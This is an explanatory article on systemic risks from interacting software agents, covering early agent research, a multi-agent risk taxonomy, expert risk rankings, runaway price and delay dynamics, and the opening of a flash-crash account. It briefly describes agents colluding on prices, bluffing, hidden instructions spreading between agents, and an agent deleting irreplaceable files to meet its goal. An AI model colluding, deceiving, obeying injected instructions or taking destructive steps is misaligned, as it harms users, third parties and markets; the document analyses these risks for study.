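# Systemic risks from agent-based software built without regard to its social and environmental context

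## What is agent-based software, and what counts as its context?

Agent-based software consists of programs, called agents, that observe their surroundings and act on them towards a goal without a person directing each step. Agents set prices in online shops, bid in electricity markets, answer customers and write code, often for owners who have never dealt with one another. When many agents work side by side, each one's actions change the conditions for the others, and the whole system can fail even when every program works as its designer intended. That danger grows when designers attend to each agent's task but leave out its context, which includes the people, institutions and physical surroundings in which it will work. *The agent hell* (Zambonelli and Luck, 2005) takes this fault to its extreme in an imagined world of worst practices.

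The standard definition of an agent predates today's language models. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) defines an agent as a self-contained computer system in some environment, "capable of flexible, autonomous action in that environment" to meet the objectives its designers gave it. Autonomy separates an agent from an ordinary software component. When one part of a conventional program calls another part's function, the function runs. An agent that receives a request may carry it out, refuse it or reply with a counter-offer, depending on its goals and state at that moment.

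One example of an agent is a program that buys electricity for a house with a battery and an electric car. It reads the meter, the weather forecast and the hours when the family needs the car. When the house will run short, it tells the agents of several supply companies how much electricity it needs, collects their bids and accepts the best one. The family is this agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Each supplier's agent has its own company as its principal and a different goal. A neighbour on the same street cable who has no agent and takes no part in the deal is a third party, someone an agent affects but does not act for.

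The household agent and the suppliers' agents form a multi-agent system, meaning several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them together. They don't need to exchange messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. Two household agents that only watch and move the same price are linked in this sense.

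The energy market is also an open system. Agents from different designers can enter and leave it, no single party is in charge, and nobody has a design for the whole. Jennings concluded that such a system is whichever independently built programs are interacting at a given moment.

Designers accept this looseness because central plans are easily disrupted. In Jennings's example, a factory draws up one schedule for the day and has to abandon it when a machine fails. Several firms instead gave every part and every machine an agent, and let the part agents negotiate each part's path along the production line. By Jennings's account, output rose and breakdowns disrupted the lines less.

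### Four properties that weaken the designer's hold

*Towards a paradigm change in computer science and software engineering* (Zambonelli and Parunak, 2004) compares factory control, sensor networks, mobile computing and file-sharing networks, and identifies four recurring properties: situatedness, openness, local control and local interactions. Agent researchers already used the same four properties to describe multi-agent systems.

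Situatedness means that software runs in an environment that it senses and changes. All software has surroundings, but programmers used to hide them behind a component that looked like any other part of the program. The electricity price that the energy agent reads depends on the weather and on demand, including the agent's own. Its designer could treat the price as just a number that arrives every half hour, but a test against last year's prices would miss the agent's effect on the price, because recorded prices do not rise when the agent buys. Zambonelli and Parunak wanted designers to model the environment explicitly, with a marked boundary and influences running both ways across it.

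In an open system, the agents present can change. For example, a new supplier may enter the market with an agent that the household agent's designer has never seen. The two agents may share a message format but have different rules for how long a "fixed" price lasts. Zambonelli and Parunak regarded common formats as only a small part of the problem. When components can join, leave and form new ties freely, it becomes hard to say which system a component belongs to, and so hard for a designer to know what to test.

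Control is local: each agent has its own flow of control, so no single program directs the order of events. Strangers would matter less if one did. Older parallel programs also ran many processes at once, but programmers synchronised them tightly to keep the result predictable. A family's agent and a power company's agent are not synchronised in this way. The family can switch off its own agent, but it cannot make a supplier's agent hold an offer open, and nobody can switch off the whole market.

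The effects of local interactions can spread through a system, so keeping interactions local is not a reliable safeguard. An agent senses and directly affects only a nearby part of the world, and it deals with few others. The household agent has data on its own meter and the bids it receives, but not on the load at the street's transformer or the deals made next door. Yet one family's purchase may lead a supplier's agent to raise its next bid, which sends another house to a second supplier, whose cheap power then runs out. Zambonelli and Parunak likened this spread to phase transitions in physics, and added that a slight change in which agents interact can completely alter the whole system's behaviour.

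They concluded that no one can describe such a system by following its parts one by one. A chemist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking molecules, and an energy market full of agents would need similar measures, such as total load or the spread of prices. Testing also has to change, because checking each program for errors is no longer enough. A tester has to ask whether the whole system behaves acceptably and how it and its environment affect each other.

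This argument is conceptual. It draws on other people's findings and includes no measurement of how much control a designer loses. Zambonelli and Parunak thought some loss of control could be worthwhile, because forcing full control on a highly interactive system could have greater drawbacks than letting useful behaviour emerge, and could sacrifice most of the system's computational power. Jennings described the same trade-off, in which designers can regain predictability through formally analysed protocols, rigid hierarchies or limits on an agent's dealings, but lose flexibility. The loss of control is therefore partly a choice, though in an open market the household agent's designer can make that choice only for that agent.

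### Agents built on language models

In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) chooses the steps. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through software tools and observes the outcome, which feeds into the next plan. The software around the model, called the harness, translates the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and may pause for a person's approval. Verbs such as "plan" describe a pattern of output here and do not imply human-like understanding.

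Such an agent, told to keep this month's bill under £100, might plan to compare tariffs, open the suppliers' websites, find that one company has withdrawn its night rate, and revise its plan. The agent is useful because it can respond to the withdrawn rate without a rule written for it, but for the same reason its designer cannot list its actions in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 widely used products, set a practical threshold for what counts as an agent. A product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer, work from vague instructions, and do most of a task independently, leaving critical decisions to its principal.

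Large companies have taken up agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Respondents were describing their own employers, and other surveys suggest caution. According to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority have it in meaningful production use, and multi-agent systems at scale are even rarer.

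The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32 per cent used AI of any kind, up from 16 per cent a year before. Since agents are one kind of AI, at most about a third of UK businesses were using them early in the year.

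These agents deal with other owners' agents less than the sales figures might suggest, but more than some companies realise. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and reported in August 2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands sub-tasks to several others. When companies dealt with each other through agents, often only one side used them. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers are still represented by people. Interaction between different owners' agents is more advanced in pricing and bidding. Large retailers run agents that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and an automated bidder trades for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, much as the household agent would on a smaller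 scale. Such agents can affect others even if they don't contain a language model.

Other encounters between agents are unplanned. If a company builds a customer-service agent for human callers and some callers send agents of their own, the company has a multi-agent system that it only partly controls. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, and warn that such a company may place itself in the wrong tier. The company may not notice that it is dealing with other agents, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products they studied do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI.

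### Social, political and environmental context

In agent research, "environment" means surroundings in general, such as a room's temperature, a road network or a shared database. Ecology is one part of it. Weyns, Parunak and colleagues (2004), in *Environments for Multiagent Systems*, described the environment as an essential component of a multi-agent system. Ten years later, Weyns, Michel and colleagues wrote in *Agent Environments for Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers in this period had become more aware that agent systems consist of more than agents. An agent's context includes both the environment, meaning the physical and computational surroundings that agents sense, change and share, and the social rules and political arrangements in which the agent works.

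The social part of context consists of roles, authority and norms. A norm is a rule about what agents in a given role may, must or must not do, with a consequence for breaking it. Jennings argued that designers must represent such relationships explicitly, since an agent that chooses its interactions at run time will behave differently towards a peer and towards a manager. In a house shared by two parents, a teenager and a lodger whose rent includes heating, the designer must decide whose instructions the agent may follow, and on which matters. If the designer assumes a single "user", the agent will give the teenager's request to charge a scooter at peak hours the same priority as the parents' limit on the bill.

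The political part of the context is who decides, who gains and who is responsible for harm. The contract between the family and the supplier can't settle these questions for everyone, because it binds only the two of them. Suppose the agent sells the battery's charge back to the grid every evening at a generous rate set by a regulator or a company. The family gains, but other customers may be paying for it. The designer has to ask who is responsible when the agent's deal harms someone who had no say in it.

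The environmental part concerns what happens to a shared resource if every other agent does what this one does. The resource may be physical, like the street's transformer, or computational, like the servers that answer requests for prices. Those servers can easily handle one agent that requests a new price every second, but a million such agents may overload them.

The parts of the context overlap in practice. When demand exceeds an electrical transformer's capacity, the situation involves a physical limit, a political decision about who goes without power, and a norm of waiting one's turn.

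### Emergent behaviour and systemic risk

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and that nobody can infer from any single part. It can be welcome, as with a market price that balances supply and demand. Jennings nevertheless counted it as one of the two main drawbacks of agent-based software, the other being that the pattern and outcome of each interaction are unpredictable.

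Systemic risk is the risk of harm to a whole system or a large part of society, rather than only to one user. The term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply it to socio-technical systems, which combine people and technology, and distinguish it from technical failure of the agent system. For example, if the platform on which energy agents trade stops working and every house falls back on a standard tariff, the agent system has failed but society is barely affected, whereas a blackout caused by the agents would be a systemic harm.

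A bug in one agent differs from either. If the household agent reads pence as pounds, it rejects every bid and leaves the car uncharged. One family suffers, and a programmer can find and fix the faulty line. But 10,000 agents without any such fault could still overload the network if each had orders to charge a car as cheaply as possible. When the price dropped at midnight, every car would start drawing 7 kilowatts, adding 70 megawatts of demand within a minute. If the network could not carry the load, homes without an agent would also lose power. An inspector who read each agent's code would find that it did what its principal asked. The remedy is to change how the agents interact, for example by staggering tariffs or capping the street's total load.

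Some failures belong to both kinds. Reid and colleagues point out that when many agents are copies of one design, a single flaw can repeat across the population. Different products can also share flaws if they use the same underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If the pence-for-pounds error were in a model used by thousands of household agents, an ordinary bug would cause systemic harm.

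## What have agent researchers warned of, then and now?

Agent researchers began warning of such failures in the 1990s, long before language models could run agents. Zambonelli and Luck (2004) gave the warning a vivid name in *Agent hell*, an article in the magazine *Computer*, and published a slightly longer version in *IEEE Potentials* the next year.

### A world full of agents

Zambonelli and Luck's scenario starts from pervasive computing, the idea that computers would shrink and spread until they were part of everything. They imagined cities, homes and clothes full of connected computers, each hosting one or more agents that monitor their surroundings and act for people automatically. They hoped this technological "heaven" would arrive soon, but warned that it could easily become a living hell without proper engineering.

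Much research at the time aimed to make agents more intelligent and autonomous, or to work out how much people could delegate to them. In *Agent hell* (2004), Zambonelli and Luck argued that a discipline for engineering whole systems mattered just as much. They reasoned that nobody can control every agent or every change in the environment, so designers need ways to predict how large numbers of agents will interact, and some form of control that keeps the system easy to maintain.

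A house might have two agents from different makers, one that opens the windows when the air is stale and one that turns up the heating when a room gets cold. A more capable heating agent would react sooner to the cold from an open window and waste more energy. Even an agent that could detect the open window would need permission to close it, and neither maker has decided who gives that permission.

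Zambonelli and Luck wanted the new discipline both to advertise agent technology enthusiastically and to study its limits and dangers. These jobs are hard to combine because a field that promotes a technology has reasons to play down its faults. Their warning was a thought experiment that wasn't based on any actual system failure, and it seems to have had little influence. The University of Modena's record of their 2004 article lists one citation in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

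*Larry's Nightmare Scenario*, an undated comic story from MIT's computer science laboratory, describes a similar nightmare. A home computer system torments a man every night. When his phone battery dies, the system sends its messages to his wireless headphones. He takes out the headphones' batteries, and misrouted messages set off the car alarm. He smashes the PC, but the program restarts on a remote server with its settings intact, and he has to pay someone a fortune to disable it. Apart from the misrouting, the system does what engineers usually want and keeps working through one breakdown after another.

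### Bad practice in the 1990s

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had already called for safe agents in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. They described an agent that is told to get a disk below 90 per cent full and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. Their example involves one agent working for one person, and the harm comes from an order that left out something any human assistant would have understood.

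In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* (1998), Wooldridge and Jennings listed mistakes they had seen in a decade of building multi-agent systems. They admitted their evidence was anecdotal. They feared a backlash like the one against expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules and had been oversold. Managers were reading a forecast that agents would bring in $2.6 billion by 2000 and starting projects without knowing what the agents were for. These projects had no criteria for success, so their failure could seem sudden.

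One of the pitfalls was having too many agents. Connecting *n* agents takes at least *n* − 1 channels, and letting every agent talk to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten agents would then have 45 channels, a hundred would have 4,950, and 10,000 household energy agents would have almost 50 million. Wooldridge and Jennings thought that a system with more than about ten agents could be too complex to manage, and that trying to predict the behaviour of a much larger one was futile. Often a developer could only run the system repeatedly and watch what happened.

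Even that method has a weakness, because developers usually built the prototype on one computer, where they could follow every agent from a single control panel. That panel no longer exists once the agents are spread over a real network. Wooldridge and Jennings called it a dangerous fallacy to assume that the prototype's results would carry over. They also criticised developers who grouped agents as equals and expected order to appear without any structure.

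A year later, in *Software Engineering with Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1999) replaced the warning about too many agents with one about agents that interact too freely. Their example of a remedy was a British Telecom system that prepared quotes for installing customers' networks. Each department and each employee had an agent, and the agents negotiated over who would do which job. To limit communication, agents outside a department dealt with a single representative of it, and one contract could cover, say, 50 customer checks. Wooldridge and Jennings said that using representatives limited the scope for unexpected emergent behaviour, but conceded that the project needed stronger testing and evaluation.

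Both lists deal almost entirely with the project and its software. The "political" pitfalls are overselling agents and becoming dogmatic about them, and "society" means the society of agents. The British Telecom system gave no quote to a customer who failed the vetting, yet no pitfall covers the harm to a customer the agents reject by mistake.

Other authors paid more attention to context. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (Nwana and Ndumu, 1999) takes the example of an agent that books travel. The agent has to find timetables and free seats in many companies' databases, whose internet addresses change too often for a designer to write them into the program. Nwana and Ndumu complained that many research papers, like the hype about agents, dismissed such problems.

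In *The Social Life of Information* (2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued that enthusiasts had left social life out of their idea of software agents. When people buy and negotiate, they rely on trust, custom and tact as well as information, and may change the rules of a bargain while they are making it. On this view, a better search method would not enable an agent to do these things.

### The AgentLink forecast and the missing boom

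In the more optimistic *Agent Technology*, Luck, McBurney and colleagues (2005) drew up a ten-year roadmap for AgentLink, a network of 192 organisations with European Commission funding. They offered it as one possible path, not a prediction, and divided it into four phases.

In 2005, most multi-agent systems were in a first, closed phase, in which one team designed all the agents for one company. In the second phase, systems would cross company boundaries, but a single team would still design the agents. In the third, any designer's agent could join systems in a particular field, such as procurement, if its behaviour met published standards. In the fourth, open systems would span many fields, and agents would learn how to behave by taking part, without first having to prove that they followed the rules.

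Luck and colleagues expected these last systems to have properties, "both good and bad", that their designers had not imagined. They saw a conflict between adaptability and predictability, because an agent that can adapt to unexpected situations can also behave in unexpected ways. They wrote that balancing the two was an unresolved problem in both theory and practice. They noted that some systems were already too complex for any team to understand in detail, and suggested that this lack of understanding might explain the large power failures in North America and Italy in 2003.

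The weakest part of the roadmap turned out to be its forecast that 12 per cent of organisations that develop software would adopt agent technology by 2010, and 35 per cent in the long run. Luck and colleagues assumed the 35 per cent figure and took the growth rate from object-oriented programming, an earlier and very successful way of organising software. Their own review of the market was less encouraging, because the research firm Gartner had placed intelligent agents in the "trough of disillusionment" after years of hype.

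The boom in agent-based software did not come when expected. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, reported that only 1 to 2 per cent of participants at that year's AAMAS, a leading agent conference, came from industry. Researchers had produced usable methods and mature tools, but even the applications presented at the conference made little use of them.

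Agent researchers have repeatedly predicted a world crowded with agents, and low adoption gives some reason to discount today's warnings. It does not refute the early warnings, though, because they were about what would happen if agents spread without an engineering discipline. The label "agent" is also a poor guide to how widely agents are used. Luck and colleagues expected many successful products, such as automated auction bidding, not to carry the name, and today's pricing and bidding programs fit that description.

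The sceptic's argument about timing is stronger. Language-model agents have now spread through large companies, but Reid and colleagues found in 2026 that organisations still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. The roadmap gave two reasons why closed systems would remain in demand, and better models do not remove either: many problems can be solved without an open system, and organisations that might share one can struggle to agree on its objectives or worry about its security.

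### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Twenty years after the roadmap, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave a more systematic account in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They excluded any risk that could arise in much the same way with one agent and sorted the rest into three failure modes, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

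Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model, which had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 per cent), while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent). The result shows that two agents can each follow a sensible local rule and still block an emergency vehicle, but it does not estimate how often this would happen on real roads, because the models are now several generations old and the experimenters had trained them to follow conflicting conventions.

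Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose two neighbours share a limited electricity supply, and each one's agent starts charging a car at six o'clock because the other might take the capacity first. The fuse blows, though both families would have preferred to take turns. This can happen even when each agent is aligned with its principal, so Hammond and colleagues do not consider such alignment sufficient.

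Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. The pricing agents of two petrol stations, for example, might both learn that undercutting brings retaliation, and keep prices high without any agreement between the owners.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively. This is a more specific version of the claim in *Agent hell* that smarter agents are not enough.

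The taxonomy also has seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of the three failures. They can overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. Each could arise in a market where household agents buy electricity:

| Risk factor | What causes the trouble | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | A supplier's agent hides its spare power, and households pay too much |
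| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the whole group | One agent passes on a false report of a power cut, and hundreds repeat it |
| Selection pressures | Training or customer choice rewards bad behaviour | Families choose the agents with the best deals, which are the ones that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | All the agents move to the cheap hour, make it expensive, and all move back |
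| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises | Two homes could share a battery, but neither agent can rely on the other to return the power |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | One agent detects empty houses and another plans routes, and together they can guide a burglar |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attack | A hidden instruction takes over one agent, which passes it to others that trust it |

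The taxonomy comes with thirteen case studies, ranging from real events, such as the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices, to experiments with language models. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and that they had almost entirely neglected the benefits of such systems. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how much trouble to expect.

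### How 272 experts ranked the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated the severity of 24 AI risks, including multi-agent risks, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

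Multi-agent risks did not rank among the five most severe risks. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks shared the highest mean severity, 3.49, followed by concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information if organisations and governments carried on as before. Assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures, they still put it above 10 per cent for five risks, and between 5 and 10 per cent for the others, including multi-agent risks.

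Even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would be alarming, but these figures are averages of personal judgement, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warned that the definitions of catastrophe may not be equivalent. An expert thinking of a $100 billion loss is answering a different question from one thinking of a million deaths. The experts also assessed each risk separately, so the percentages cannot be added together.

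The ranking may understate the role of interaction between agents. The 24 categories come from a database whose compilers assigned each risk only to the category that fitted best. A cyberattack by a thousand cooperating agents could therefore count under cyberattacks, and a false report that agents pass along under false information. Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or states, which can bring poorly tested agents into use.

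The panel also considered people whom Wooldridge and Jennings had left out. It judged that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### What the early authors missed

The early authors were right about emergent behaviour and the state of engineering. Luck and colleagues described the design of multi-agent systems in 2005 as largely ad hoc. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) uses the same term for how developers now combine language-model agents, and calls the engineering discipline around them "strikingly immature". Developers have no established practice for managing versions of an agent or for detecting drift in its behaviour after an update to the underlying model. The manifesto promotes its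 own engineering doctrine, which gives its authors a reason to portray current practice as bleak, but a company can check for these specific gaps.

Nobody in this early group planned for general-purpose language models. Wooldridge and Jennings advised developers to use as little AI as possible at first, and quoted Etzioni's estimate that intelligent agents are 99 per cent computer science and 1 per cent AI. The roadmap relied on standard message languages and special programming languages for agents. A language-model agent can negotiate with a stranger's agent in ordinary English before anyone has agreed on a standard. In this respect, such agents resemble those in the roadmap's fourth phase, but they did not need the standards of the third.

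Early researchers also worried about agents that differed too much to understand one another. Today many agents from different companies share the same few families of underlying models. Wooldridge and Jennings advised developers to license an existing agent design or copy a published one instead of inventing their own. That was sensible advice for a single project, but when thousands of projects follow it, they can all inherit the same flaw.

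The early remedies were also designed for agents built by engineers. Wooldridge and Jennings wanted developers to write specifications, verify designs and run tests. A landlord can now write one paragraph of instructions to set up an agent that chases late rent, and may never have heard of these steps. The landlord may know the tenants better than an engineer would, but has no easy way to find out what the agent will do when a tenant's agent replies. *Larry's Nightmare Scenario* came closest to anticipating this problem. Its subtitle is a call for "user-level programming and debugging", meaning tools that would let someone like John correct the system himself.

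## How does a network of agents run away?

A runaway interaction is a chain of responses between agents that grows or repeats until something outside it stops it. This can happen even when no program is faulty. For example, a landlord's rent agent and a tenant's agent could both follow reasonable instructions and still send each other increasingly harsh messages all night. Whether the chain grows depends on how strongly each agent reacts to the last move, how old its information is and how many other agents it triggers. In simple models, a designer can calculate the threshold at which each of these factors makes the chain grow.

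### Gain: a textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the prices until he worked out the rule behind them. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

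One full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Engineers call this product the gain of the loop. If it is above 1, the price grows by the same proportion every round, and after *n* rounds a starting price *P* becomes *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when the laboratory first saw it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, 10.78 times as much. The number of rounds this took is ln 10.78 ÷ ln 1.2684, or ten. Reaching the same peak from a more ordinary price of $100 would take 52 rounds. At one round a day that is more than seven weeks, so probably neither seller had looked at the listing for some time.

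Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. A programmer who checked either rule alone would have found nothing wrong. Prices grew because the two rules interacted. Since profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any bordeebook markup above 0.17 per cent would have made prices grow.

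A gain below 1 can also cause trouble. Two sellers who each undercut the other by profnath's tiny margin would halve their prices about every 204 rounds. Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on its output. A fixed price ceiling and floor would have stopped the loop whatever the multipliers. Somebody eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's price.

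### Delay: agents that act on old news

Agents can also destabilise a system when no price or quantity can grow without limit. In the late 1980s Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart studied "computational ecosystems", networks in which many programs compete for shared resources and none has complete or up-to-date information. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* (Youssefmir and Huberman, 1995) describes the simplest version, in which agents choose between two resources, such as two servers. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average *a* times a minute, and picks whichever server looks better.

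Let *f* be the share of agents on the first server, and *r*(*f*) the probability that an agent picks that server when it reconsiders. If the agents' information is *T* minutes old, the share changes according to

d*f*/d*t* = *a*[*r*(*f*(*t* − *T*)) − *f*(*t*)].

Agents are less likely to choose the first server when it is more crowded, so *r* falls as *f* rises, with steepness *b*. If *b* = 2, one extra percentage point of crowding cuts the probability of choosing that server by two points.

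Suppose 1,000 agents would ideally split evenly between two servers, but 600 have ended up on the first. With *b* = 2, an agent that reconsiders now picks the first server with probability 0.3. If the information is fresh, agents react less strongly as the crowd shrinks, until the split is even. If the information is old, agents keep leaving the first server after it has stopped being crowded. They overfill the second server, and some minutes later they all start moving back.

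How old is too old? Write *u* for a small departure from the balanced share. Near the balance the equation becomes

d*u*/d*t* = −*a* *u*(*t*) − *ab* *u*(*t* − *T*).

Trying a solution of the form *u* = e^(λ*t*) gives λ = −*a* − *ab* e^(−λ*T*). The departure dies away if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive. On the boundary between the two, the system swings back and forth at a constant size, which means that λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω. The real part of the equation then requires cos(ω*T*) = −1/*b*, and the imaginary part requires ω = *ab* sin(ω*T*), which equals *a*√(*b*² − 1). Solving for *T* gives the critical delay:

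*T*c = arccos(−1/*b*) ÷ (*a*√(*b*² − 1)).

With *a* = 1 per minute and *b* = 2, this is 2.094 ÷ 1.732, or about 1.2 minutes. If the agents react twice as steeply (*b* = 4), the limit falls to 28 seconds. If they reconsider twice as often, the limit halves. Agents that are quicker and more sensitive to small differences therefore need fresher information. If *b* is 1 or less, no angle has the required cosine, so no delay can upset the balance.

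A network can also run away when the institution policing the agents, rather than the agents themselves, has old information. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models an institution that punishes rule-breaking based on how much of it occurred some time earlier. This system too has a critical delay, which gets shorter as the institution responds more sharply. In simulations with 240 agents, those that reacted immediately to the current level of enforcement were perfectly stable without delay. With a delay of eight steps or more, 96 per cent of their runs went into what Itkin calls runaway, meaning large but bounded swings. Agents with a fixed policy never did. Agents that learned from past punishments did so in 66 per cent of runs with a delay of 20 steps, though they were often unsteady even without a delay. Itkin describes the underlying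 equation as "a caricature, not a forecast", and the agents were simple programs with no language model.

One remedy in computational ecosystems is to stop the agents from all reacting in the same way. Suppose a share *m* of them has current information and the rest has old information. Near equilibrium, the steadying pull is then proportional to 1 + *bm* and the delayed push to *b*(1 − *m*). No delay can destabilise the system if the pull is larger than the push, which happens when *m* exceeds (*b* − 1)/(2*b*). For *b* = 2, it is enough for just over a quarter of the agents to have current information.

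Agents can come to use different strategies without anyone assigning them. Hogg and Huberman's scheme, in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), rewards agents that use effective strategies, so those strategies spread. When most agents rush to the same server, an agent with different timing can find the emptier one and do better, and others adopt its strategy. In an example that Youssefmir and Huberman calculated, 99 per cent of the agents began with the same delay. The agents' use of the two resources was chaotic at first, then settled as they spread out over 100 strategies.

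The rewards stabilize the system only temporarily. Once it is balanced, all the strategies earn equal rewards, so the mix of strategies drifts at random. Eventually too many agents react the same way again, causing a burst of instability that lasts until the rewards restore order. Youssefmir and Huberman saw such bursts in a simulation with 5,000 agents, so large numbers alone did not smooth them out. When agents switched strategy more often, the bursts were shorter but more frequent.

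Making agents less sure which server is better lowers *b*, which also calms the system. *Beliefs and Cooperation*, a 1994 study of groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a common good, reports that enough uncertainty or diversity stabilises opportunistic agents whatever the delay. But it also makes the system less efficient, because uncertain agents drift towards an even split even when one server is much faster. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) went further and proposed selectively misinforming agents. That might work inside one company. In an open system, the agents' owners would have to accept occasional false reports for the common good, and they seem to have little reason to do so.

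### Spread: how many others does each agent set off?

A message can run away even if no agent exaggerates it and nobody's information is old. Suppose an agent that receives a false report of a power cut contacts *k* others, and each of them believes it and passes it on with probability *p*. On average each active agent then sets off *kp* new ones. With four contacts each, a probability of 0.2 gives *kp* = 0.8 and a probability of 0.3 gives *kp* = 1.2. Starting from 100 agents, the average number newly active at each step is:

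| Step | *kp* = 0.8 | *kp* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 |
| 20 | 1 | 3,834 |

At 0.8, the report reaches about 500 agents in total, 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8), and then stops spreading. At 1.2, it keeps spreading as long as there are new agents to reach. A software update that made agents slightly more trusting could move a network from 0.8 to 1.2, and so could giving each agent two more contacts without changing its judgement.

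These are averages, and chance matters a great deal at the start. With *k* = 4 and *p* = 0.3, about 60 per cent of chains that begin with a single agent still die out. The others slow down when they start to meet agents that already have the rumour. If each agent ignores messages it has seen before, the rumour typically takes hold in about 31 per cent of a large, randomly connected population before it stops. Agents that keep no record of old messages lack that protection. Two agents that always answer each other have a *kp* of exactly 1, so their exchange neither grows nor dies out. One such exchange between language-model agents went on for nine days.

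### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Real markets mix these mechanisms. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and largely recovered within about ten minutes. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote it and released their findings that September.

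At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous, a mutual-fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and the company wanted protection against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

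At first other traders absorbed the contracts. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. When outside buyers ran short, high-frequency programs quickly passed contracts among themselves. The broker Themis Trading credits Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, with naming this "hot potato" volume.

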